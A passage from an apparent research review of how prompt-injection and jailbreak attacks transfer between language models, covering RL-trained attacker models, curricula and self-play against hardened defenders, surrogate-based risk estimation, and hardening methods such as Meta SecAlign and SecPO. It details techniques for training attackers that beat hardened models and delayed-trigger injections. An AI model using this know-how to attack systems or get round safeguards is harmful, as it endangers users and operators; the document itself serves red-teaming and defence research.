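Gupta and colleagues use this to explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer. Two 2024 studies, by Schaeffer and colleagues and by Rando and colleagues, found that such images almost never transferred between vision-language models, even when the attacker optimised an image on eight models at once. In many of these systems, a component called a projector converts the picture into the language model's internal numbers, and each system learns its own conversion. An altered picture is therefore more like a change to the language model's internals than a change to its text. When Gupta and colleagues optimised the projector's output instead of the picture, the attacks did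 transfer.

Fine-tuned versions of one model are an exception. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved 13 versions. Internal attacks transferred well among them, and the average cosine similarity of their representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. A lightly hardened surrogate may therefore remain vulnerable to the same internal attacks as a target that shares its base model. However, the experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, and hardening that deliberately changes internal representations could stop these attacks from transferring.

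### Why a hardened opponent gives so little to learn from

A search for a single text can use the surrogate's probabilities to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. An attacker model that practises against a closed model usually learns only whether each attempt succeeded. In the standard training method, the attacker makes $K$ attempts at a task, and each attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training then encourages or discourages each attempt according to

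$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If every attempt fails, each reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing. The same happens if every attempt succeeds.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, express the chance that a group contains both outcomes as

$$\Lambda_K=\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-s)^K-s^K\big]$$

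where $s$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and the average is over tasks. With eight attempts per task, an opponent that falls half the time gives a usable group 99% of the time. One that falls 1% of the time gives a usable group about 8% of the time, and one that falls once in 10,000 attempts less than 0.1%. The formula is symmetric, so an opponent that falls 99% of the time is as uninformative as one that falls 1% of the time. The RL-Hammer attacker that beat the standard Llama every time therefore had little left to learn from it, although its attacks almost never worked on commercial models.

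Training an attacker can also go wrong when only a few attacks succeed. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained attackers against the hardened Meta-SecAlign-8B and found that the standard method converged on the few wordings that happened to work. The attacks became nearly identical, which made the attacker even less likely to find better ones. Rare successes also had too little influence on training. With one success in eight attempts, the method gives the success a weight of 2.65 and each failure −0.38, so the seven failures together count as much as the success, even though each failure shows only that one wording didn't work.

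PISmith adds a reward for variety when attacks become too uniform, and gives successful attacks more weight when they are rare. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, its attacks on Meta-SecAlign-8B succeeded 87% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer and 5% for the standard method. Its success rate fell to 9% without the reward for variety and to 57% without the extra weight. The attacker was trained on only 100 examples from one of the benchmarks, so what it learned carried over to new tasks. These tests all targeted the same model, so they don't show transfer between models.

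Giving successes more weight doesn't help when every attempt fails. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) therefore has another language model compare each attempt with the best so far and estimate which is more likely to work, so the attacker gets a graded reward even when both fail. Removing this comparison made little difference against GPT-4.1-nano, an easy target, where success fell from 97.7% to 95.1%. Against the more robust GPT-5-nano, success fell from 36.6% to 25.0%. The full method succeeded about 22% of the time on difficult tasks with the hardened Meta-SecAlign-70B, while ready-made templates never exceeded 3%.

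A model makes the estimate from the text alone, so it may favour attacks that merely look promising. A hardened open-weight surrogate gives a better signal, because its own probabilities show how close an attempt came to succeeding. This is a practical reason to use one even if hardening does not otherwise improve transfer.

### Opponents in order of difficulty

RL-Hammer addresses the shortage of successful attacks by training the attacker against an easy model and a robust one together. Wen and colleagues noticed that an attacker training on an easy model sometimes found tricks midway that also worked on a robust one, but lost them as it specialised further. When it trains against both, the attacker gets partial credit for breaking one model and full credit for breaking both, so training can reinforce those tricks when they appear. An attacker trained this way against Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o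 succeeded against GPT-4o 98% of the time.

This stops working when the gap between the opponents is too wide. *Climbing the Hill* tested the method on GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, two 2026 OpenAI models, of which Terra is the more robust. It proposes a curriculum in which the attacker faces a series of increasingly robust opponents. The attacker moves to a new opponent only if it already beats that opponent occasionally, so training never starts with only failures. The table shows the percentage of 560 test cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

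| Opponents during training | On GPT-5.6-Luna | On GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Final target only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and final target together | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4 | not tested |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 87.5 | not tested |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | not tested | 1.6 |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8 | 45.0 |

The choice of first opponent made a large difference. An attacker that had learned to beat GPT-4o-mini still failed almost completely on Luna, so it had almost no successes to build on in the next stage. The same thing happened when an attacker went straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra. The paper attributes the first opponent's effect to its robustness, and GPT-5-nano is much harder to attack than GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-5-nano also belongs to the same series as the final targets, and the experiment does not separate the effect of robustness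 from the effect of similarity to the targets.

An attacker model therefore learns most from training against a model of intermediate robustness, and the best level of robustness rises as the attacker improves. Image surrogates also worked best when mildly hardened, but that was because hardening changed their gradients, whereas here it changes how often the attacker succeeds during training.

The results provide less evidence on whether training against Terra, the last and hardest opponent, improves attacks on other models. Adding the Terra stage raised success on Luna from 87.5% to 93.8%, and single-attempt success from 66.3% to 69.6%. These gains are small, the attacker had already practised against Luna, and extra training against any suitable opponent might have produced them.

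### Attackers and defenders that train together

A curriculum needs models of the right difficulty, and self-play supplies them by training the defender as well. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which an attacker and a group of defenders improve at the same time. In each round, the attacker receives a scenario, a goal and one place where it may insert text, such as a single search result. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that change anything a real attacker couldn't reach.

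The attacker earns a reward for a successful attack. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and for completing the user's original task, so it gains nothing by ignoring everything it reads. As the defenders become more robust, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones. Practising against several defenders discourages the attacker from learning the quirks of just one. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest reinforcement learning runs.

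GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. In scenarios from the second Gray Swan competition, it succeeded more often than either the human participants or GPT-5.5 acting as the attacker. It also worked on defenders and scenarios not in its training. These comparisons measure the whole system, including the scale of training and the chance to revise attacks, so they don't show how much the improving defenders contributed. The results also aren't transfer in the strict sense, since GPT-Red normally tries its drafts on the model it is attacking.

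OpenAI then used GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6. In September 2026, the much smaller attacker from *Climbing the Hill*, which started from a 4-billion-parameter open-weight model, still beat two versions of GPT-5.6 after practising against them. Hardening against one strong attacker evidently left weaknesses that another could find by training against the hardened model.

*Adversarial Example Games*, a 2020 paper by Bose, Gidel and colleagues, applied an earlier form of this idea to image classification. It set up a game between a network that alters images and a classifier that learns to resist the alterations. The attacker could not query the classifiers it aimed to fool, so the classifier in the game served as a surrogate that became harder to fool as it trained. The paper proved that, under its assumptions, the best attacker in such a game can fool any classifier of the type it trained against.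 GPT-Red has no comparable guarantee, because its opponents are large language models, which do not share a simple definition.

### Transfer of texts and transfer of skill

Unlike a fixed text, an attacker model can adapt its wording to a new task, but sometimes it adapts little. Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer often settled on one template that it wrapped around any goal, and a person could have used that template without the attacker model. When they rewarded variety, the attacker often changed capitalization or added irrelevant text instead of finding new strategies.

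Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of transfer by building fixed texts on GPT-5-nano, training an RL-Hammer attacker against the same model, and then using both on other models. The table gives success rates (%), first for one attack goal across 16 banking tasks and then for eight combinations of task and goal from several domains.

| Target | Fixed texts, one goal | Trained attacker, one goal | Fixed texts, varied tasks | Trained attacker, varied tasks |
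|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 22.9 | 48.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9 | 4.2 | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5 | 2.1 | 15.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7 | 0.0 | 55.8 | 0.0 |

The fixed texts did at least as well as the trained attacker everywhere, although they came from five source tasks and the attacker had practised on 114. The attacker had seen only banking tasks, which probably hurt it on the varied ones. The fixed texts had their best result on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the agent completed the user's own task only 6.7% of the time under that attack, compared with 50% without an attack, so a user would probably notice that something had gone wrong.

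Skill transferred much better in *Climbing the Hill*. After finishing its training on Terra, the attacker attacked six models it had not encountered before, with no further training. The table gives its success rates (%).

| Target | Single attempt | Within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD (hardened) | 49.0 | 87.1 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4 | 47.3 |
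| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2 | 35.5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6 | 21.8 |

Before training, the same attacker model had almost never succeeded against any of these six models. However, the paper did not test attackers from earlier stages of the curriculum on them. An attacker trained only against GPT-5-nano might have done nearly as well on some of them, and without that comparison we can't attribute the transfer to Terra's robustness.

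The attacker also succeeded less often on tasks that differed more from its training tasks. It had trained only on software-development tasks from GitHub. Against GPT-6-Luna, it succeeded within ten attempts in 80% of software-development tasks, but in only 47% of everyday tasks and 15% of shopping tasks.

Training the attacker against a close relative of the target helped far more than training it against a robust but unrelated model. After further training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the attacker succeeded on the newer Muse Spark 1.3 in 73.9% of cases within ten attempts, compared with 22.0% for the version whose training ended with Terra. Meta had reported that 1.3 was more resistant to prompt injection than 1.2, so the attacker's skill transferred from a weaker model to a stronger one, the opposite of the usual direction in the competitions. The extra training may account for part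 of the difference, but the result fits the finding by Angell and colleagues that attacks transfer best between similar models.

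## Estimating a deployed model's risk from an open-weight surrogate

A developer or an outside tester can also use transfer attacks from an open-weight surrogate to estimate how vulnerable a deployed model is. A high success rate is clear evidence of a weakness, but a low one may mean that the deployed model is robust or that the surrogate was a poor choice.

### Why a transfer test gives a lower bound

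Let $r_T(a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ on target $T$ over a fixed set of inputs. A determined attacker would use the attack with the highest rate. Attacks built on a surrogate are only some of the attacks that exist, so

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} r_T(a)\ \ge\ \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_S} r_T(a)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains every attack within the attacker's limits and $\mathcal{A}_S$ contains those the tester built on surrogates. The transfer test measures the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the left. Adding a surrogate makes $\mathcal{A}_S$ larger, so its maximum can rise or stay the same but never fall. The average over surrogates can fall, so the best result is the one that matters.

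The bound can be very loose. Fenaux and colleagues found that tests using only standard surrogates understated the damage to hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers by a factor of 3.73.

Suppose a tester sends 200 transferred attacks and none succeeds. If each attack independently has the same chance $p$ of working, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{200}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 0.0149$$

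The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the transfer rate is below about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound.

This limit assumes that the 200 attacks are independent. If they are ten variants each of 20 ideas, and the variants of an idea succeed or fail together, the test has only 20 independent results and the limit rises to about 14%. Even if the true rate were 1%, an attacker with 100 independent attacks would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

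More importantly, the 1.5% applies only to attacks produced in the same way from the same surrogate. A direct search of the target could succeed more often, because it can find attacks that the surrogate would never have led to. For example, attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but people who attacked Opus directly did sometimes beat it.

### Choosing the best surrogate on separate data

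A tester who tries several surrogates and reports the best result can overstate the target's vulnerability. Suppose ten surrogates all have a true transfer rate of 10%, and the tester sends 50 attacks from each. The highest of the ten observed rates will average about 17% by luck. A tester who reported that figure as a lower bound would be wrong, because none of the surrogates has a true rate above 10%.

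The remedy is to choose the surrogate using one set of inputs and measure its transfer rate on another. In the example, new attacks from the chosen surrogate would succeed 10% of the time on average. The tester could also choose the surrogate using other public models as targets and save all attempts on the real target for the final measurement.

The two sets should have no source images or harmful requests in common, since attacks made from the same starting point tend to succeed or fail together. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits and tried them all on 100 target networks. For each example, they recorded the share of targets it fooled. This share had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all the examples, but only 0.02 on average among examples made from one image. The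 100,000 examples therefore provide little more information than 1,000 independent ones would. If a tester put some variants of an image in the first set and the rest in the second, the second set's results would mostly repeat those of the first.

### What can be estimated without the target

In the digit experiment, the targets had the same design, training data and training procedure as the surrogate and differed only in their random starting weights. The examples still fooled a target only 8% of the time on average. Katzir and Elovici repeated the test with VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, where the average was 36%.

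They also built matching examples on two VGG-19 surrogates that differed only in their starting weights, using identical attack settings, to see whether one surrogate's results would predict the other's. In 80% of cases, the two agreed on whether an example fooled a given target, but much of that agreement came from examples that fooled no target. Without those examples, the agreement was only 27%.

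An average success rate measured on one kind of model may not apply to another. The digit examples succeeded 8% of the time against neural networks but 74% of the time against random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Across examples, success on the forests had a correlation of only 0.24 with success on the neural networks.

A tester with no access to the target can therefore estimate an average transfer rate from other public models, provided the target is similar to them, but can't predict whether a particular attack will work. Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is a poor tool for attackers who must not fail, such as someone trying to evade face recognition at an airport, for whom even a 20% chance of detection is too high.

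That argument doesn't apply to attackers who lose little when an attempt fails, such as someone who sends many prompts to a chatbot or hides instructions on many web pages. The attack in these experiments also stops very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, so a small difference between models can make it fail. Ordinary transfer attacks use their full budget to go well past the boundary. Mądry and colleagues found that such attacks can succeed almost every time between standard networks of the same design.

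### Choosing surrogates by similarity to the target

If no single surrogate covers all of a target's weaknesses, a tester needs a way to choose several. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose using some that resemble the target and some that do not. The similar ones should share many of the target's weaknesses, and the dissimilar ones may reveal weaknesses the similar ones miss. Mapping all the weaknesses is infeasible, so Cox and Bunzel use similarity between the networks as a proxy.

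Their measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. The tester runs the same images through both networks and records the internal numbers each network produces. For each network, the tester then makes a table of how alike those numbers are for every pair of images. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables after centering, which removes their row and column averages, the score is

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

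This is the cosine similarity between the two tables, which runs from 0 to 1. Two networks score highly if they represent the same images as similar, for instance two dogs but not a dog and a truck. The networks can have different numbers of internal units, because the score compares only the relations between images.

Cox and Bunzel recommend more than two surrogates, and preferably five or more. At least one should score about 0.55 or higher against the target, and at least one about 0.35 or lower. They base these thresholds on earlier work in which most pairs of convolutional networks scored between 0.32 and 0.57, so the chosen surrogates should include some near each end of that range.

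They propose using regression to estimate risk from the results, but they don't specify the variables or the data for fitting it. They report no experiments, so the method is untested. Angell and colleagues provide some support for the general idea. They used a different similarity measure and found strong transfer between some dissimilar language models as well as between similar ones.

CKA also requires the target's internal activations, which an outside tester normally can't see. Cox and Bunzel have in mind organisations that test their own models before release. Such an organisation could also attack its model directly, so the transfer test would mainly show what an attacker without access might achieve.

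A regression of this kind could be fitted to pairs of public models whose similarity and transfer rates are known. It would predict the transfer rate to the target, not the success rate of the best attack. To estimate that success rate, a tester would have to assume a ratio between the two, and the result depends heavily on which models the ratio comes from. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, the ratio of transferred to white-box success averaged about 0.18 for hardened classifiers, so a 2% transfer rate would imply a white-box rate of about 11%. The ratio was about 0.9 for one pair of hardened image encoders, which would imply a white-box rate of only 2.2%.

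### Measuring risk by the attacker's compute

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the attacker made. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures that effort in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Running a language model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations, and computing gradients takes about $4NL$ more. The total includes operations for the target model, any model that helps write the attack, and the model that judges the replies.

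For each attack they give the attacker a budget of up to ten steps and record the share of trials that succeed within $\lambda$ steps, $\hat R(\lambda)$. They also record the average number of operations used by then, $\bar C(\lambda)$. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve. One summary of the curve is the compute an attacker needs to reach a 50% success rate:

$$C_{@0.5}=\min_\lambda\big\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\big\}$$

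If the attack does not reach 50% within the budget, this value is infinite. A second summary, average efficiency, is the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of compute used, so attacks that succeed early score higher.

The table gives some of their results on 200 harmful requests, with compute in trillions of operations. GCG is the gradient-based suffix search. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the request after each refusal, and JailBroken wraps the request in ready-made templates.

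| Target | Attack | Success within ten steps (%) | Compute to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GCG | 99 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GCG | 73 | 399.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | JailBroken | 99 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | JailBroken | 94 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | GCG | 36 | not reached |
| Qwen3-4B | PAIR | 98 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | GCG, transferred | 15 | not reached |

GCG needs about 20 times as much compute against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smaller one, while the templates need less than three times as much. A tester who measured only GCG would conclude that size had made the model much safer.

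The last row shows the transfer experiment. Ehghaghi and colleagues built suffixes on Qwen2.5-0.5B and used them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model although its weights are public. (They name Tulu3-8B-DPO as the surrogate in their methods section, but Qwen2.5-0.5B in their results.) The compute per step grows with the number of parameters, so searching on the surrogate takes about a sixteenth as much compute as searching on the target would.

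Success on Qwen3-8B rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off at 15%. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that suffix quality and the target's robustness limit the success rate, and that more compute would not raise it past 50%. The plateau is real within their budget, but that budget was only 1,280 trials (ten steps with 128 trial prompts each), compared with 256,000 in a full GCG run.

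The surrogate, Qwen2.5-0.5B, may also have been too easy to attack. The paper's general procedure ends a search as soon as it succeeds, and attacks on this model succeeded 99% of the time. If the transfer runs followed that procedure, most suffixes stopped improving once they worked on the surrogate, so a larger search budget would have changed very few of them. A harder surrogate would have kept the search going longer, but the experiment doesn't show whether the resulting suffixes would have transferred better.

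The results include no direct attack on Qwen3-8B, so we can't tell how far the 15% falls below what an attacker could achieve. PAIR, which needs only the model's replies, succeeded against the smaller Qwen3-4B 98% of the time. Qwen3-8B may be more robust, but the success rate of a direct attack on it could easily be several times the 15% lower bound.

A lower bound also fails if the judge counts harmless replies as successes. In one of the paper's examples, PAIR started from a request for help downloading pirated files undetected and, after nine rewrites, had turned it into a question about sharing open-source software. The target answered, and the judge, a small Llama model, marked the harmless reply as unsafe. Testers need to check a sample of the successes by hand before they treat the success rate as a minimum.

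### What a surrogate leaves out

A deployed system includes more than a model. Its developer may also add filters, instructions and tools, monitor users, and replace the model with a newer version. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on these surrounding controls as on the model itself.

If the tester attacks only a bare model, leaving out each part shifts the estimate in its own way:

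| Left out | Effect on the estimated risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Too high | A filter that only blocks can stop a working attack but can't make a failed one work |
| System prompt | Either way | It may warn the model about attacks, or give it a role that makes it more compliant |
| Tools | Usually too low | They give attackers more places to hide instructions and more damage to cause |
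| Account monitoring | Too high for repeated attempts | The developer can suspend an attacker before an attempt succeeds |
| Later model updates | Either way | New training may close old weaknesses or open new ones |

Filters can greatly change the estimate. If 10% of transferred attacks succeed against the model alone and a filter stops 95% of those, only 0.5% succeed against the full product. The 10% is still a lower bound for the model, but a transfer test gives a lower bound for the product only if the tester sends the attacks through the product, including its filters.

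Testers can add some of the missing safeguards to the surrogate. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found 47 weaknesses in the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B and replayed the clearest ones against request filters, response monitoring, further training and access controls. Combining defenses blocked more attacks but slowed the system and could block harmless requests.

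Replaying old attacks against a filter probably overstates its protection, since a real attacker would adapt to it. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each of 12 published defenses and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The correction for the surrogate's missing filter should therefore be smaller than a replay test suggests.

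Tools introduce weaknesses that no test of the model alone would find. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. A surrogate without the same tools and software would not have had those flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, so a risk estimate made before the fix would have been out of date.

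Account monitoring matters most against an attacker who needs many attempts. A transfer attack can succeed on the first try, which leaves little to detect beforehand. Account monitoring is also less useful against prompt injection, because the attacker may not have an account.

Updates meant to improve a model can make it easier to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open-weight model. After the first stage of instruction training, the JailBroken attack succeeded 50% of the time. This rose to 67% after training on human preferences and to 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Safety training can protect against one attack but make another more effective. In Qwen3-4B, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%.

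These errors don't reliably cancel. The estimate from a bare chat model is likely too high for a heavily filtered chatbot that refuses long runs of suspicious requests, and may be far too low for an agent that reads strangers' emails and can send money.

### Direct access to the target

Evaluators with access to the deployed system avoid many of these problems. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version and access to the model's unedited reasoning. If "railfree" means without the usual safeguards, evaluators could run the same attacks on both versions to measure directly how much the safeguards reduce the attacks' success, which they cannot do with a surrogate. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication.

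In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement that went further, in which a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It says it can't publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

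In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce that together cover the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or controls, according to the company's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Neither pilot is designed to measure how often jailbreaks or prompt injections succeed.

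Critics question how much access the evaluators will have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

Even when an outside assessor has deep access, the public can be left with little evidence to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the supporting evidence. An assessment of attacks might be redacted even more heavily, since a working attack is dangerous to publish.

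Anyone can run a surrogate test without the developer's permission, publish the surrogate and the method, and let others repeat the work. But nobody outside the company knows how much less the test finds than a direct attack on the deployed model would.

Direct access to the deployed model also gives only a lower bound on its risk, because a white-box search is only one kind of attack. In one of the tests on hardened image encoders, a transferred attack slightly outperformed the white-box search. But direct access allows a stronger search and a test of the complete system, so the bound should usually be higher and more relevant than one from a surrogate.

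The two approaches would be most useful together. An evaluator with temporary access could run transferred and direct attacks on the same deployed system, score them the same way and publish only the two success rates. Outsiders could then use the ratio between them to interpret later surrogate tests of similar systems without seeing the attacks. They would need a new ratio after any major change to the model or its safeguards.

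## Whether red teams should harden their surrogates

Nearly every deployed language model has had some training against attacks, so a red team that works on an undefended surrogate is attacking an unusually easy target. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six fixed attack templates on the undefended Llama-3.1-8B, and in 98.1% of cases at least one of them made the model follow an injected instruction. A search for attacks on that model would usually end almost immediately, with an attack no stronger than a template.

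Weak attacks can fail on a hardened surrogate, which forces the search to continue. Hardening the surrogate tends to produce attacks that work better on hardened targets, and among image classifiers mild hardening often helped against standard targets too. But the training takes compute, the search becomes slower, and the team may learn the weaknesses of one defense instead of the target's.

### Hardening an open-weight language model

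The easiest way to harden a model is to add a warning to its prompt, which, unlike training, doesn't change the model itself. This probably does little to improve a surrogate. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that beat models with prompt-based defenses and those that beat the same models without them, so a search on such a surrogate would probably find much the same attacks as a search on an unhardened one.

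*Meta SecAlign* describes how the hardened Llama models in several of the studies above were trained. The method starts from a public collection of ordinary instructions, each with some data to work on, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish. A program inserts an unrelated instruction into the data. The undefended model then answers the original request without the insertion, and separately answers the inserted instruction alone. Training uses the first answer as the one to prefer and the second as the one to avoid. This produces 19,157 examples without human labels or harmful requests. Untrusted data also gets its own message type, so the model can learn to ignore instructions in those messages.

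Training then minimises

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\,(m-m_0)}\right)$$

where

$$m=\log\frac{P(\text{right}\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x_{\text{inj}})},\qquad m_0=\log\frac{P_0(\text{right}\mid x_{\text{ref}})}{P_0(\text{wrong}\mid x_{\text{ref}})}$$

The model is trained to prefer the right answer over the wrong one, and $x_{\text{inj}}$ is the input with the insertion. $P$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $P_0$ those of the undefended model, so $m$ and $m_0$ measure how strongly each model favours the right answer. The loss shrinks as $m$ rises above $m_0$, at a rate set by $\beta = 0.1$. In Meta-SecAlign, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is also $x_{\text{inj}}$.

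The table gives results (%) for Llama-3.3-70B before and after this training.

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, general instructions (SEP) | 99.7 | 4.0 |
| Attack success, tool use (InjecAgent) | 53.8 | 0.5 |
| Attack success, white-box GCG search | 98.1 | 47.1 |
| Science questions answered (GPQA Diamond) | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Web tasks completed (WASP) | 62.2 | 59.5 |
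| Tool-use tasks completed (AgentDojo) | 59.8 | 84.5 |

The drop on web tasks is the largest in the paper's eight tests of usefulness. The gain on AgentDojo is specific to this Llama model, which often got stuck in loops or failed to make a usable tool call before the training. Three other models, from 4 to 109 billion parameters, lost one to two points on the same benchmark.

One of SecPO's two changes to the recipe is to set $x_{\text{ref}}$ to the clean input, because an undefended model's behaviour on an injected input is a poor reference for how a secure model should behave. Suppose the undefended model gives the wrong answer a log-probability 100 higher than the right answer on the injected input, and 100 lower on the clean input. If a half-trained model gives the two answers equal probability on the injected input, its Meta-SecAlign loss is $\log(1+e^{-10})$, or about 0.00005, so further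 training barely changes it. Its SecPO loss is $\log(1+e^{10})$, or about 10, so training still changes it substantially.

SecPO also trains on much stronger attacks. For every example, an automated search makes 240 attempts to beat the current version of the model, and training uses the best one. The table compares the resulting models with the undefended and Meta-SecAlign versions. It gives attack success (%) on SEP and average scores (%) on six tests of usefulness.

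| Base model | Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed templates | 98.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Search, up to 800 tries | 100.0 | 89.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained attacker, ten tries | 98.7 | 95.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Usefulness | 46.9 | 47.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed templates | 98.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Search, up to 800 tries | 100.0 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
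| Qwen3.6-27B | Trained attacker, ten tries | 98.1 | 94.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Usefulness | 88.9 | 88.4 | 89.1 |

For a red team, the Meta-SecAlign versions look like the most useful surrogates of the three. They withstand templates, so a search has to improve its attacks, but a sustained search still usually succeeds. It would take a controlled comparison to determine whether the attacks it finds also transfer better.

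Chen, Peng and colleagues did not need to run a new attack search for Qwen, because they reused the attacks saved from the Llama run in its training examples. With Meta-SecAlign's loss unchanged, the saved attacks alone cut the success of the 800-try search on Qwen from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new loss cut it to 13.3%. With SecOPD, a hardening method for models that reason before they answer, the saved attacks cut the same search's success from 86.7% to 34.4%. Attacks found on a small Llama evidently exploit a weakness that Qwen shares, although these results measure the attacks' value for training and not how often they beat Qwen directly.

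Reusing attacks also saves most of the compute.

| Base model | Method | Reported time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | under half an hour on 8 H100s | under 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign | 7 hours on 8 H200s | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SecPO, new attacks | 18 hours on 16 H200s | 288 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecPO, saved attacks | 7 hours on 8 H200s | 56 |

The 288 GPU-hours do not include the compute used by the commercial models that wrote and judged the attacks. With 240 attempts on each of 19,157 examples, the judge had to score about 4.6 million replies.

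### What a harder surrogate costs the search

Training is a one-time expense, but a slower search adds to the cost of every attack. Chen, Peng and colleagues ran the 800-try search on 80 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3.6-27B. SecPO raised the average number of tries needed for a successful attack from 109 to 227, and the average cost from $5.92 to $34.90.

These averages count only the searches that succeeded, so they understate the slowdown. The search succeeded in about 80% of cases without SecPO, but in only 7 of the 80 cases with it. If every failed search used all its tries, an attacker needed about 300 tries per success without SecPO and about 8,600 with it, nearly 30 times as many. SecPO also hinders an attacker model that learns from its own successes, because it leaves so few to learn from.

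Using a hardened surrogate can also lead to attacks that beat one defense but fail against others. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, image attacks built through a weak cleaner mostly failed against stronger cleaners. The paper recommends a surrogate that leaves few parts of the image open to attack, because an attack confined to those parts is less likely to rely on something the target removes.

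*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found a gap of this kind in the released Meta-SecAlign-70B. Injected instructions meant to act immediately never succeeded, but those that lay dormant until a later user message succeeded 11.8% of the time, because the training had covered only a single turn. A search on this surrogate that allowed delayed attacks would come to favour them, and they would be useless against a target whose developer had trained for that case.

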